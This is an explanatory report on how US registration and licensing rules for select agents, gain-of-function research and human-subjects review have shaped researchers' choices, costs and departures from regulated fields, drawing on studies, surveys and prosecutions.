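# How registration and licensing mandates change the behaviour and location of researchers

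## What do registration and licensing rules ask of researchers?

Registration and licensing mandates require scientists or their institutions to identify themselves to an authority, or get its permission, before doing work that could harm other people. In the United States, such rules cover research on dangerous pathogens and on human subjects, and some experiments that could make a disease more dangerous. Comparable duties apply to chemicals, drugs, medical devices and nuclear material, and *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for the most advanced AI models. Governments adopt these rules to reduce the chance of accident or misuse. The rules also make the work slower, more expensive and legally riskier, and researchers may respond by dropping it, changing it, moving it or disclosing less about it.

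### From notification to prohibition

The lightest duty is notification, telling an authority about a single event, such as a laboratory accident or the shipment of a pathogen. Registration is an ongoing duty to tell an authority who you are and what you do or hold, and work may proceed once you have filed. For example, a factory that makes food for American consumers gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its name, address, contact details and types of food. Vetting adds a check on named people, so the authority can bar an individual even when the employer is in good standing. Licensing requires permission before the work starts, and the authority can refuse it, attach conditions or withdraw it later.

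The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* goes further than licensing and nearly prohibits variola, the smallpox virus. Anyone who makes, acquires or possesses the virus without the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services faces at least 25 years in prison.

A rule's name doesn't reliably show how strict it is. McKernon and colleagues want a registry for AI models with no licensing requirement, and they cite the American programme for dangerous pathogens as an existing registry. But a laboratory in that programme may not handle a listed pathogen until the government issues a certificate, so its "registration" is effectively a licence. Institutions also register their biosafety committees with NIH, the main American funder of medical research. A draft policy that NIH (2026) published in August would instead require them to submit a written assurance, which is not called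 a licence but needs NIH's approval and lasts four years.

The American pathogen rules went through most of these steps in about eight years. Morse (2015), a government scientist who co-chaired the committee behind the first version, recounts the history in *Pathogen Security*. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used a faked letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. No law barred him from having them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress legislated in 1996, and from April 1997 anyone who shipped or received a listed pathogen had to register, but laboratories that only stored one did not. In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) which laboratories held the bacterium,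 but the list it got was probably incomplete because of this gap. Acts of 2001 and 2002 then barred certain people from possessing listed pathogens and extended registration to everyone who held them.

Registration and licensing rules can apply to people, institutions, materials, projects, products or grants, and the choice affects how a researcher can avoid them. A rule about people still applies when a scientist changes employers. If the duty falls on an institution, a single failure can put all its covered projects at risk. A rule based on a list of materials doesn't cover unlisted ones, however similar. If a rule applies to a type of project, an investigator may be able to redesign the work so that it no longer qualifies. A rule about a product applies to any company that wants to sell it, and a condition on a grant applies only where the grant money goes.

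### Three American regimes

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on a US government list that includes anthrax, Ebola, plague and ricin. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration and related security risk assessments* prohibits anyone from possessing, using or transferring a select agent without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies. The certificate covers one physical location, named agents and named activities, and lasts up to three years. The government must approve any change in advance and may inspect the laboratory first. Each person who wants access must pass a security risk assessment, a federal background check that screens out "restricted persons". These include people under indictment for or convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug users, people whom a court or other authority has committed to a mental institution,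 and nationals, other than US permanent residents, of countries that the US designates as sponsors of terrorism. For the 13 agents that officials judged most open to misuse, laboratories must also assess staff's suitability before granting access and continue to do so afterwards. Knowingly possessing a select agent without registration carries up to five years in prison, and possession by a restricted person carries up to ten. Refusals are rare. In 2023 the Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the system, denied access to 17 people and had 8,599 active assessments, but these figures leave out anyone who didn't apply because they expected to fail.

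Rules on human subjects let a committee decide whether a study can go ahead. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects*, known as the Common Rule, applies to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. The institution assures the government in writing that it will comply, and its institutional review board (IRB) must then approve each study before it starts, apart from exempt categories such as many surveys, interviews and classroom studies. The board includes at least one member from outside the institution and one whose main concerns are not scientific. By majority vote it can approve a study, demand changes or refuse. It considers whether the investigators have minimised the risks, whether the expected benefits justify the remaining risks, and whether subjects are chosen fairly and will give informed consent. It reviews riskier studies again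 at least once a year. An agency may not spend money on a study that has skipped these steps, and it can cut off an institution's support and count the failure against the same investigators when they next apply. A parallel rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Provisions* on review boards, applies based on the product being tested, so it also covers drug and device trials that companies pay for themselves. The FDA can disregard data from a trial that no board reviewed, which is a serious threat to a firm that needs the data to get its product approved.

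Dual-use research of concern is life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Federal agencies worked under policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017, and a 2024 replacement was one day from taking effect when a presidential order of May 2025 sent it back for revision. In July, the United States Government (2026) replaced them all with a policy centred on gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. The policy bans federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which seeks or substantially risks any of seven outcomes, such as easier transmission, resistance to treatment or a wider range of hosts, where the consequences for society could be severe. Work that could produce such an outcome needs a recommendation from an independent review body, which has a target of 90 days. Applicants must attest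 in writing whether their proposal falls into either category, and a committee at their institution assesses the risk of any proposal that might. A researcher whose project unexpectedly turns dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours. After a false attestation or a failure to report, both the scientist and the institution can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years. NIH's notice to grantees, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps projects already flagged on pause until the agency sets its own requirements.

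The Common Rule directs ethics review boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, but much of the dual-use policy concerns those effects. An experiment can therefore pass ethics review and still lose its funding under the dual-use policy.

Funding conditions also apply less widely than the select agent rules do. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. It called the select agent programme a partial exception, and noted that federal policy otherwise mostly does not regulate privately funded research. The United States Government acknowledges in its 2026 policy that stopping privately funded gain-of-function work would take new legislation. Still, a university that takes any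 federal life-science money must report potentially dangerous gain-of-function work that other funders support, and the new grant terms will allow suits over false certifications under the False Claims Act. A company with no federal grants needs a certificate to keep plague bacteria lawfully, but it can disregard the dual-use policy, at some risk to its chances of federal money later.

### How researchers can respond

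Researchers can respond to registration and licensing rules in five ways. The most obvious is compliance, which means filing the forms, passing the checks and continuing the work. Exit means leaving the regulated line of research. Substitution means staying in the field but switching to materials, methods or questions that the rule does not cover. Relocation means moving people, projects or study sites to a place with different rules. Underreporting means failing to disclose holdings, projects, results or incidents as a rule requires. A single laboratory can combine these responses, for example by registering one project, sending another to a partner overseas and not reporting a spill.

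How researchers can avoid a rule depends on the rule. When a rule covers only listed pathogens, they can switch to an unlisted relative, which may answer much the same question. Moving abroad is harder than it looks, because some US rules still apply there. The Common Rule covers federally funded studies abroad, although an agency head may accept a foreign country's procedures as equivalent, so moving such a study may change little unless its funding changes too. The smallpox law applies to American nationals anywhere in the world.

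A simple inequality captures the choice. A researcher complies when

V − C − R ≥ A

V is what the work is worth to the researcher, counting money, reputation and interest. C is the burden of compliance, in money and time. R is the legal risk, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. It is above zero even for people who mean to obey, because anyone can break a detailed rule by accident. A is the value of the best alternative, minus the burden of switching to it. Exit becomes attractive when the researcher's skills are worth nearly as much in another field, and substitution when similar unregulated work is available. Relocation is attractive only when moving is easy and the destination has lighter rules. Underreporting becomes attractive when disclosure is burdensome and detection is unlikely, though concealment carries its own legal risk, which must be subtracted from A.

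In a hypothetical example, a microbiologist values her project on a newly listed bacterium at 100 points. The burden of compliance subtracts 30 points and the risk of an accidental violation subtracts 5, leaving 65. She complies because every alternative is worth less. Working on a harmless relative of the bacterium would be worth 60, moving the project abroad 55 and starting in a new field 40. Hiding her cultures would avoid the burden of compliance, but a one-in-ten chance of a 500-point penalty would lower the project's expected value by 50 points, to 50.

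Her best choice can change even if the forms get no longer. Suppose the rule becomes a licence that the authority refuses one time in five, after she has spent the 30 points on security. If refused, she falls back on the harmless relative. Applying is then worth 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 − 30 = 58, less than the 60 she would get by switching to the relative at once. If the rule instead stays a registration but the chance of catching hidden cultures halves, the value of concealment rises to 75, which is more than complying is worth.

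Institutions make the same calculation, sometimes before the scientist does. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, since a university needs secure rooms, a responsible official or a review committee whether it has one affected laboratory or ten. Institutions with little regulated work will therefore probably give it up first. V also leaves out benefits to everyone else. A scientist may decide against a vaccine project that could save many lives but would produce few papers, even though the public would gladly have paid the compliance costs.

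### Why the effects are hard to measure

The pattern the inequality describes is hard to find in data because other changes usually accompany a new rule. The anthrax letters of 2001 frightened the public, brought a surge of research money and led to new legislation, all within a short time. The legislation may have deterred some research even if papers on anthrax became more common, because the new money could have outweighed that effect. Any scientists who left the field may have done so because of the new rules or because they had become more afraid of the germ.

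Analysts usually estimate what would have happened without a rule by looking at a comparison group of similar research that the rule did not cover. The estimated effect is the change in the regulated group minus the change in the comparison group. One study that Morse describes, by Dias and colleagues, used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the select agent rules, as the comparison. Papers per million dollars of funding fell for anthrax and Ebola, but they also fell for *Klebsiella*, from 26 to 17, over the same period. A before-and-after comparison of anthrax and Ebola alone would have attributed the whole drop to the rules.

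The comparison is imperfect because *Klebsiella* research probably received nothing like the surge of biodefence money that anthrax research did, so subtracting its trend does not remove the effect of that money. Morse adds that the study did not account for the nature of the research or for the rising price of animals and of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. Scientists switching from a listed bacterium to an unlisted one can also distort a comparison, because each switch shrinks the regulated group and enlarges the comparison group, so the subtraction counts it twice.

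Often there is no figure from before the rules took effect. Laboratories that only stored pathogens did not have to register until after the 2002 Act, so nobody has a full count of how many gave up their pathogens to avoid registering. Critics of the rules have suggested that curators destroyed many microbial collections for this reason, but Morse points out that it is unclear how many had already disappeared for lack of money. Surveys of registered scientists do not fill the gap because they miss those who quit. The effects of rules that work through grants are inherently hard to measure, because an agency that pauses a project suspends permission and funding together, and no statistical method can easily separate their effects.

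Changes to the list offer a better way to study the rules' effects. The government reviews the list every two years, and added the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus in 2005 and the SARS coronavirus in 2013. A researcher could compare work on each newly listed virus with work on close relatives that stayed off the list. This comparison would not fully isolate the effect of listing, because officials add a virus when they come to see it as more dangerous, and the same change of opinion may attract some scientists and put off others.

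## Did scientists leave the field under the Select Agent rules?

Some scientists left the field, but more joined it. After Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002, the number of people publishing on anthrax and Ebola rose while federal funding for both grew quickly. Authors also joined and left the field faster, and each million dollars of funding produced far fewer papers. The number of registered institutions has since fallen, although changes to the list of regulated agents may explain part of the decline.

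### How the rules tightened

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes the 1996 Act to the difficulty of prosecuting Larry Wayne Harris for buying plague bacteria. Officials learned of his order largely by luck. According to Morse, Harris telephoned the culture collection to complain that his vials were late, and the staff became suspicious when he described the experiments he planned. Police later found the unopened vials in the glove compartment of his car.

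The 1997 rule was mild, covering only transfers of the 42 agents and toxins on its list. Congress had told officials to keep dangerous pathogens available for legitimate research and teaching. The American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 of its members to comment on the draft.

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred restricted persons and set a prison term of up to ten years for anyone who knowingly held a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that research or another peaceful purpose did not reasonably justify. Even scientists with clean records now had reason to worry about a forgotten vial. The 2002 Act closed the storage loophole and added pathogens of livestock and crops. When CDC posted the resulting rule that December, it estimated that the rule would affect more than 1,500 institutions and that each would spend between $23,400 and $730,400 on it in the following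 year, as Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents*.

*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) describes two scandals that led to further amendments to the Select Agent rules in 2012. The FBI identified Bruce Ivins, who had worked for 30 years at the Army's infectious disease institute, as the sender of the anthrax letters. At Texas A&M, a researcher without select agent approval caught brucellosis from a contaminated animal chamber in an approved laboratory. The amendments added suitability checks and stricter physical security for the most dangerous agents.

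### What a laboratory had to do

Under the Select Agent rules, a university that wanted to keep a listed bacterium had to appoint a responsible official, accountable to the government for its whole programme. It then had to file an application listing its rooms, its agents, the planned work and everyone who would need a background check. Jonsson, Cole and colleagues (2013), in *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs*, describe the other requirements from experience at American containment laboratories. The laboratory needed locks, an alarm that alerted security staff or the police, and an inventory giving the identity, source, date of receipt, number of vials and volume of every stock. The responsible official had to physically check the vials each quarter. If an investigator retired or died, the university had to account for any stocks left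 in the freezer. Since 2012 the most dangerous agents have also required at least three physical barriers, such as a fence, a locked building and a locked laboratory door.

Institutions still have paperwork to file after they register. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 changes to existing registrations, about four per institution, and 677 of them added or altered a description of the scientific work (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025).

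The government was slow to process the first wave of applications. Agencies had completed only about half of the inspections as the compliance deadline of 12 November 2003 approached, according to Perkel in *'Select agent' clearances delayed*. Nancy Connell, who directed a biodefence centre in New Jersey, had federal approval and $3 million from the Department of Defense to study how people respond to anthrax infection, but she waited nearly three years for the strain she needed, according to The Scientist's *Today's World*. John Galgiani's work on valley fever, a fungal lung disease that strikes 50,000 people a year, stopped while he dealt with the clearance rules, as Wilkie reported in *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research*. Neither had decided to leave the field, but it is hard to tell from a count of papers whether a scientist has quit or is waiting for clearance.

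### Who came and who stayed

The Scientist's *When the FBI Asks, Should Scientists Tell?* reports that before the 2002 Act passed, Ron Atlas, president-elect of the American Society for Microbiology, warned that few scientists might be willing to work under the increased scrutiny. Morse notes that more than one prominent scientist did publicly announce that they would give up select agent research rather than meet the legal requirements. Such announcements are a poor guide to how many scientists left, because people who stay don't usually announce it, and people who leave for other reasons may blame the rules.

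Dias and colleagues (2010), a team led by Elizabeth Casman at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to measure what happened. They collected research on *Bacillus anthracis*, the anthrax bacterium, and Ebola virus published before and after the legislation, excluding papers the rules would not affect, such as review articles. They also separated research that required live, virulent organisms from other research. For each pathogen they counted papers, authors and first-time authors, and mapped the network of organisations that published together to see whether collaboration spread or shrank. They compared the results with those for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, the unregulated control, and with federal grant records. Finally, they telephoned researchers to ask whether the findings matched their experience.

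The number of papers published each year on the two listed pathogens increased markedly. More new authors began working with the live pathogens after the laws passed, and growth in funding did not fully explain the increase. Research on *Klebsiella*, the control, had no such influx. However, many of the newcomers did not stay, and author turnover rose in select agent research but not in the control group.

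Both findings can be true, because a field can grow while people leave it faster. Suppose 100 scientists publish on a pathogen, and 10 leave and 10 arrive in an ordinary year. If departures double to 20 and arrivals triple to 30, the field still gains 10 people. The extra departures would not be visible in a headcount alone, nor the arrivals in the public announcements alone.

It is less clear why the newcomers left. Morse suggests that they may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. *Klebsiella* laboratories have graduate students too, but a sudden increase in funding lets laboratories take on many students at once, and many would then leave a few years later whatever the rules were. The rules could also have contributed. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's infectious disease institute, said that clearance to enter its highest-security laboratory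 took about a month when she arrived in 1998, as Grant reported in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. By 2010 a new arrival needed six to nine months just to enter the lower-security laboratory used for training. Part of that wait was due to the Army's own requirements, which go beyond the general rules. Such a wait would take up at least a quarter of a junior researcher's two-year contract.

An author who stopped publishing on anthrax may have stayed in microbiology. Some probably switched to unlisted bacteria, so publication counts for two pathogens cannot show how many left the field.

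Money probably explains much of the growth. Federal construction grants paid for 13 regional and two national containment laboratories after the 2001 attacks, as Jonsson and colleagues describe. ASIS International's *Anti-Terror Toxin Rules May Impede Research and International Cooperation, Say Experts* (2008) reported a steady increase in the number of high-security research facilities, built and planned, despite complaints about red tape. Without that spending, the same rules might well have shrunk the field. Dias and colleagues adjusted for funding, which makes it less likely that money explains all of the growth, but they studied only two pathogens and had no comparison with another country or period in which the rules took effect without the funding.

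Collaboration inside the United States also held up better than critics had feared. Dias and colleagues found that more organisations took part, and that military laboratories collaborated more on the live pathogens than before. One worry had been that research would instead concentrate in a few institutions able to afford the security, which would then decide who could work with the pathogens.

Joint papers between American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola but less common for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The select agent rules should have affected that research least, which suggests that difficulty in shipping pathogens was not the main cause of the decline. Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited international collaboration, and Hensley agreed from experience. She had spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus that had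 killed an American soldier, who had been taken to a German institute. But Hensley also blamed other countries' new laws, which had made partners reluctant to share their stocks.

### What each paper cost

The most striking change was in the number of papers per million dollars of American funding. In *'Select agent' regulations may have boosted cost of research* (2010), CIDRAP described the study as evidence that the laws had made the research more costly without stifling it. Inverting the published ratios gives the cost per paper.

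| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues described a two- to fivefold rise in the cost of select agent research, which roughly matches the raw increases for Ebola and anthrax. But *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive. Dividing each increase by the increase for *Klebsiella* takes out that shared trend:

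Anthrax: (17 ÷ 3) ÷ (26 ÷ 17) ≈ 3.7

Ebola: (14 ÷ 6) ÷ (26 ÷ 17) ≈ 1.5

After this adjustment, an anthrax paper cost about 3.7 times as much as it would have if costs had followed the *Klebsiella* trend, and an Ebola paper about 1.5 times as much. Rounding alone could put the anthrax figure anywhere from about 3.2 to 4.4, because the published "3" could stand for anything from 2.5 to 3.5 papers.

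Morse disputes that regulation caused the increase. He points out that universities were making investigators charge a growing share of their salaries to research grants, which would raise the cost of a paper under any rules. This objection is weaker against the adjusted figures, because *Klebsiella* researchers work at universities too, so the division should remove much of the effect. His other objections, about the kind of research and the rising cost of animal work, are harder to answer. Infecting monkeys with anthrax in a sealed laboratory costs far more than growing bacteria in a dish, and *Klebsiella* research rarely needs that sort of containment. If the new money shifted anthrax research towards vaccine and drug tests in animals, the cost of a paper would have risen even without the new rules.

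A sudden rise in funding also lowers the number of papers per dollar for a while, because laboratories spend the money on equipment and staff well before they publish. Anthrax was used in the 2001 attacks and probably drew more of the new money than Ebola did, which might help explain why the cost of anthrax research rose so much more under the same laws. Another possibility is that Ebola laboratories already worked under maximum containment and had less left to buy. Either way, 3.7 is probably too high an estimate of the rules' own effect on the cost of anthrax research.

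The rules did use up some research money, though. Sandia National Laboratories, a federal laboratory that works on security, surveyed select agent researchers in 2004 and 2005, and Morse reports that about 40% said they had used research funds to pay for required security upgrades. Money spent on locks would count as research funding in the figures above but would produce no papers. Some of Casman's interviewees told her that paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that money for experiments was going to cameras, guards and walls. If salaries make up most of a grant, doubling the time would nearly double the cost per paper. For those laboratories, which may have been the worst affected, the effect of regulation would then be within the range of the two adjusted figures.

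### What the remaining scientists thought

Scientists complained much more about how the rules worked than about having them. In the Sandia survey, over 20% said the regulations affected their ability to collaborate at home and abroad. Researchers in a 2006 study by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, complained mainly about the cost of security, the time lost to bureaucracy, the tedium of counting samples and the barriers to working with foreigners. But when Sutton surveyed investigators a few years later, 93.4% agreed that select agents should be regulated. Respondents rated the background check, called the security risk assessment, as the most effective part of the rules, even though it excluded people most directly.

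Dias and colleagues' telephone interviews fit this pattern. Most respondents thought that collaboration and the range of expertise in the field had grown since 2002, and they said their partnerships had survived. They also said that restrictions on shipping organisms and entering laboratories had made joint work slower and more tedious, and nearly all complained about paperwork. Casman told Grant that researchers had to record precise volumes even when moving a pathogen between containers inside a laboratory. Martin Hugh-Jones, an anthrax specialist at Louisiana State University, told Grant that meaningful research was becoming "grossly impossible". Hensley called the regulations "the price of doing business" and kept working.

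The surveys missed people who had quit, so they probably overstate how willing scientists were to accept the rules. Morse suggests that scientists who had worked with the pathogens before the rules may have resented the change, while those who entered later accepted the rules as normal. If so, approval could rise over the years as newer scientists replaced earlier ones, even if nobody changed their mind.

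Berger and colleagues later looked for some of these losses by speaking to researchers, safety staff, companies and public health laboratories about the burdens of the select agent rules and dual-use policy. They concluded that frustration may contribute to some people's decisions to leave, and that delays can lead researchers to switch to unregulated subjects. Often an institution, rather than an individual scientist, decided to stop. Some institutions gave up select agent research because security and vetting were expensive, and many that continued reduced the number of staff in their programmes or took fewer visiting scientists. Berger and colleagues did not estimate how common any of this was, and said that too few people took part to judge. Their findings help to explain why author counts and personal accounts can disagree. A student whose university has closed its programme never enters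 the field, so measures of departures don't include that student.

### The prosecutions

Respondents to Sutton's survey also worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers, and two early prosecutions had given them reason to. In 2001, Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, found old samples of anthrax-infected cow tissue while clearing out a broken freezer. His supervisor told him to destroy them, but he kept two vials. In 2002 he became the first person charged under the PATRIOT Act's ban on holding a biological agent without a justified purpose. Prosecutors later agreed to drop the charge in return for community service.

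Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University, reported in January 2003 that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory, and dozens of FBI agents came to investigate. He signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later withdrew it. Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI but convicted him on 47 counts. Most concerned money from research contracts, and three concerned sending plague samples to Tanzania without the right export permit. He went to prison for two years.

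Neither man was a terrorist, and most of Butler's convictions had little to do with biosecurity. This may have made the cases more alarming to other scientists by suggesting that an investigation into a missing vial could extend to any part of a researcher's affairs. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* described fear among prominent American bioscientists after the first prosecutions showed that the government was serious. A single well-known trial can sharply raise scientists' estimate of the legal risk (R in the earlier inequality).

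Nobody has measured how many people left because of the two cases. New authors kept entering the field in the years that followed, so any deterrent effect was too small to stop the field's growth. Official sanctions have also been rare recently. The Federal Select Agent Program did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024. It did notify the FBI of 14 matters for possible investigation, so the fear in this community of about 9,000 people is not baseless.

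### The shrinking register

The number of registered institutions has fallen since the growth that Dias and colleagues found. Morse counted over 400 registered facilities at the end of 2012, with about 13,200 people approved for access. The Federal Select Agent Program reported 291 institutions in 2015. By the end of 2024 there were 230, a fall of 21%, and 8,902 people had approval, about a third fewer than in 2012. Both totals rose during 2024, by four institutions and about 300 people.

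CDC expected its 2002 rule to affect over 1,500 institutions, but it made that forecast before anyone had to register. Starting the series with that figure would therefore not show that more than a thousand institutions dropped out. Some of those institutions may have destroyed or given away their cultures, and others may never have held a listed agent.

Even the decline since 2012 does not show how many scientists left the field. The list has changed, and an institution whose only regulated pathogen comes off it can drop its registration without changing its research. The valley fever fungus that caused Galgiani so much trouble was no longer on the list Morse published in 2015. The totals of approved people also include technicians and support staff. Budgets change too, and the biodefence boom of the early 2000s would have ended eventually.

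Institutions that withdraw rarely give a reason that shows whether the rules caused them to leave. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions gave up their registrations. All three that did so in 2024 said they no longer needed to possess or work with select agents, which could mean either that a project had finished or that the laboratory had found the rules too expensive.

Registered institutions had an average of at most 33 approved people each in 2012 and about 39 in 2024, which fits the prediction that institutions with little regulated work would give it up first. But since 2015, universities' share of the register has stayed at a little over a third, and the share of institutions holding the most dangerous agents has stayed at around half. Institutions holding those agents face the heaviest security requirements, so their share should have fallen if the burden of the rules had been the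 main reason for leaving. They may be richer or more committed to the work, but the steady share is evidence that regulation was not the whole explanation.

Transfers have fallen faster than registrations. The programme approved 463 shipments of select agents in 2015 and 231 in 2024, a drop of half. Laboratories may be sharing less because each shipment needs prior approval, or because there are fewer laboratories to share with. They could also be working from existing stocks, which would reduce shipments without reducing research.

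An institution that leaves will find it hard to return. To withdraw, it must prove that it has destroyed all its select agents or transferred them to another registered institution, and to return it must apply again from the beginning. Of the 15 new applications the programme considered in 2024, 12 had been waiting since earlier years, including two from 2019. The programme approved one of those two in 2024, and the other applicant withdrew.

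## How did human-subjects rules change research and who does it?

Human-subjects rules have slowed research, and review boards sometimes make conflicting demands of the same study. But there is little evidence that the rules drove many researchers out. About a fifth of the people leading company-funded drug trials in the United States never lead another. In a small survey of one-time investigators, the most common reason given was that they had wanted a second trial but none was available. The rules also don't cover many experiments that companies run on their own users, even where a federally funded university team would need a board's approval for the same work.

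### From protocol to approval

Ethics review affects many more institutions than the select agent rules do. In its audit *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), GAO, Congress's watchdog agency, counted about 2,300 American review boards at some 1,800 organisations, compared with 230 institutions on the select agent register.

A study starts with a protocol, the investigator's written plan for recruiting people, obtaining their consent and carrying out the research. Federal guidance says someone other than the investigator should decide whether the study is exempt from review. If it is not exempt but carries no more risk than daily life or a routine medical examination, one experienced member of the review board can often review it alone, which is called expedited review. Riskier studies go to a meeting of the full board, where a majority of members must be present, including at least one non-scientist.

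Supervision continues after approval. Most low-risk studies no longer need the yearly review that riskier ones do, but investigators must still report unexpected problems and get approval for any changes, according to guidance from Michigan State University.

### Delays and conflicting demands

Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, looked for every study with primary data on the demands of review and found 52. They counted a demand as a burden only if it added nothing to the protection of participants. Waiting for approval had delayed some projects, and boards that received identical protocols sometimes asked for different and even competing revisions. Silberman and Kahn concluded that the burden was real but that the evidence was too limited to show its size, except that studies at several sites were likely to be burdened by having each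 local board review them.

Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a single hospital-improvement study through the review boards of 14 sites. Twelve boards gave it expedited review and two sent it to a full meeting. Eleven of the sites required documented consent. Every board reviewed the same protocol, so most of this variation probably reflects how each board read the rules.

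The boards themselves were fairly quick, taking 14 days on average to approve the study, but local investigators had already taken 45 days to submit it. A study that timed only the boards would have missed about three-quarters of the wait. Patel and colleagues thought the time taken to submit might be due to unclear definitions and differing interpretations of the regulations. But the rules can't explain all 45 days, because investigators must have spent some of them on other work.

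Having one board review a study for all its sites can save time. IFP, a think tank that wants investigators to be free to choose their board, describes a trial of influenza vaccines in heart patients in which some hospitals used a central board. Those hospitals got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days at the others. The hospitals were not assigned at random, so those that used the central board may have been faster anyway. Some of them also repeated parts of the review locally. Since 2020 the Common Rule has required a single board for most federally funded American research involving more than one institution.

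Individual cases can be much worse than these averages. IFP interviewed an investigator who waited two and a half years for approval to study existing samples from a biobank. The university made the investigator use its own application writer, who took six months to produce a first draft, and contradictory edits followed. An independent board told IFP that the study would almost certainly have been exempt, and that it could have confirmed this in about a week for $1,105. IFP found this case through informal interviews, which do not show how common such delays are. *Improving the process of research ethics review* calls a target of about six weeks reasonable, but warns that boards' speed is hard to compare because they differ in staffing, workload and the complexity of the protocols they review.

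The total burden of ethics review is just as uncertain. DuBois, Chibnall and Gibbs (2015), in *Compliance Disengagement in Research*, cite a finding that American investigators spend 42% of their grant-funded time on administration. That figure comes from investigators' own estimates and covers all administrative work, so it doesn't isolate the time spent on ethics review. Universities usually pay for their review boards out of the overheads they charge on grants, rather than billing investigators directly.

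Fear of sanctions probably made universities more cautious than the rules required. Between 1998 and 2002, the Department of Health and Human Services suspended or restricted federally funded research at eight major hospitals and universities, including Duke and Johns Hopkins, for failing to follow proper review practices. According to IFP, universities then hired full-time compliance staff. The sociologist Sarah Babb argues that review boards came to focus on avoiding penalties, and that paperwork began to displace ethical judgement. A few well-known cases seem to have changed behaviour at many institutions, much as the prosecutions of Foral and Butler alarmed microbiologists.

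### Choosing another board or another study

Sponsors have responded to slow review boards by taking their studies elsewhere. Independent boards charge fees and do not belong to an institution that runs or sponsors research. They reviewed 25% of investigational drug research in 2012 and 48% in 2021, according to GAO. In 1998 four New York medical centres founded an independent board together because their own boards had been too slow to attract company trials.

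Independent review boards compete for customers, which may make them more efficient or more lenient. In 2009 GAO reported that it had sent a protocol for a fictitious medical device to three independent boards, and one approved it. That board later closed. The test doesn't show that independent boards are worse than university ones, because it covered only three boards and GAO did not test university boards in the same way. The FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

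GAO also registered a fictitious board with the Department of Health and Human Services. Department officials said they did not check whether registrations were factual, lacked the staff to do so and did not think it worthwhile.

Investigators can also change a study so that fewer rules apply. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that research on stored data or tissue falls outside the rule if investigators cannot readily tell whose it is. An investigator who wants to reuse old blood samples can therefore avoid review by removing the donors' names. This protects the donors' privacy, but the investigator can no longer contact them or link their samples to later medical records, so some questions become impossible to answer. Federal regulations also add requirements for research on children, prisoners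 and pregnant women, which gives investigators a reason to study other adults instead.

No one knows how often investigators narrow a question or avoid a group for these reasons. Silberman and Kahn included limits on the scope of research among the burdens they looked for, but could not estimate the total. Other claims rest on opinion. After Canada introduced a similar system in 1998, the sociologist Will van den Hoonaard complained of the "increasing homogeneity and impoverishment" of social-science methods (Washington Monthly, 2014). Canada answered its critics in 2010 with new guidelines that included a chapter on qualitative research.

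There is better evidence that boards affect which hospitals take part in a study. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* compares 46 sites that joined PARITY, an international clinical study, with 21 that did not. Among sites with data, 82% of those taking part had a board willing to waive consent, against 47% of the others, and 24% required a legal review, against 52% of the others. Strict boards may have kept hospitals out, although those hospitals could also have had less money or fewer staff. If the boards were the reason, the study drew its patients from places where approval was easier, and those patients may differ from patients elsewhere.

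### Investigators who run one trial

Anyone who leads an FDA-regulated drug trial at a hospital or clinic normally signs a Form FDA 1572, which lists their qualifications and commits them to follow the agency's rules. The form works much like a registration, and the trials industry has long used it to estimate how many investigators stop running trials. *Trends in clinical trial investigator workforce and turnover* (Fordyce, Roe and colleagues, 2019) found 172,453 different names on forms in the FDA's database from 1999 to 2015. Of these, 49.6% appeared only once.

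Fordyce and colleagues also reported that the number of investigators had fallen by about a third. Their yearly totals, 17,941 in 1999 and 9,387 in 2015, imply a fall of 48%, but neither estimate of the decline shows that the workforce shrank. They counted each person only in the year of their first form since 1999, so the 1999 total included people who had been running trials for years, while the 2015 total included only people new to the database. People who first appeared late in the period also had little time to file a second form, which inflated the share who seemed to have quit.

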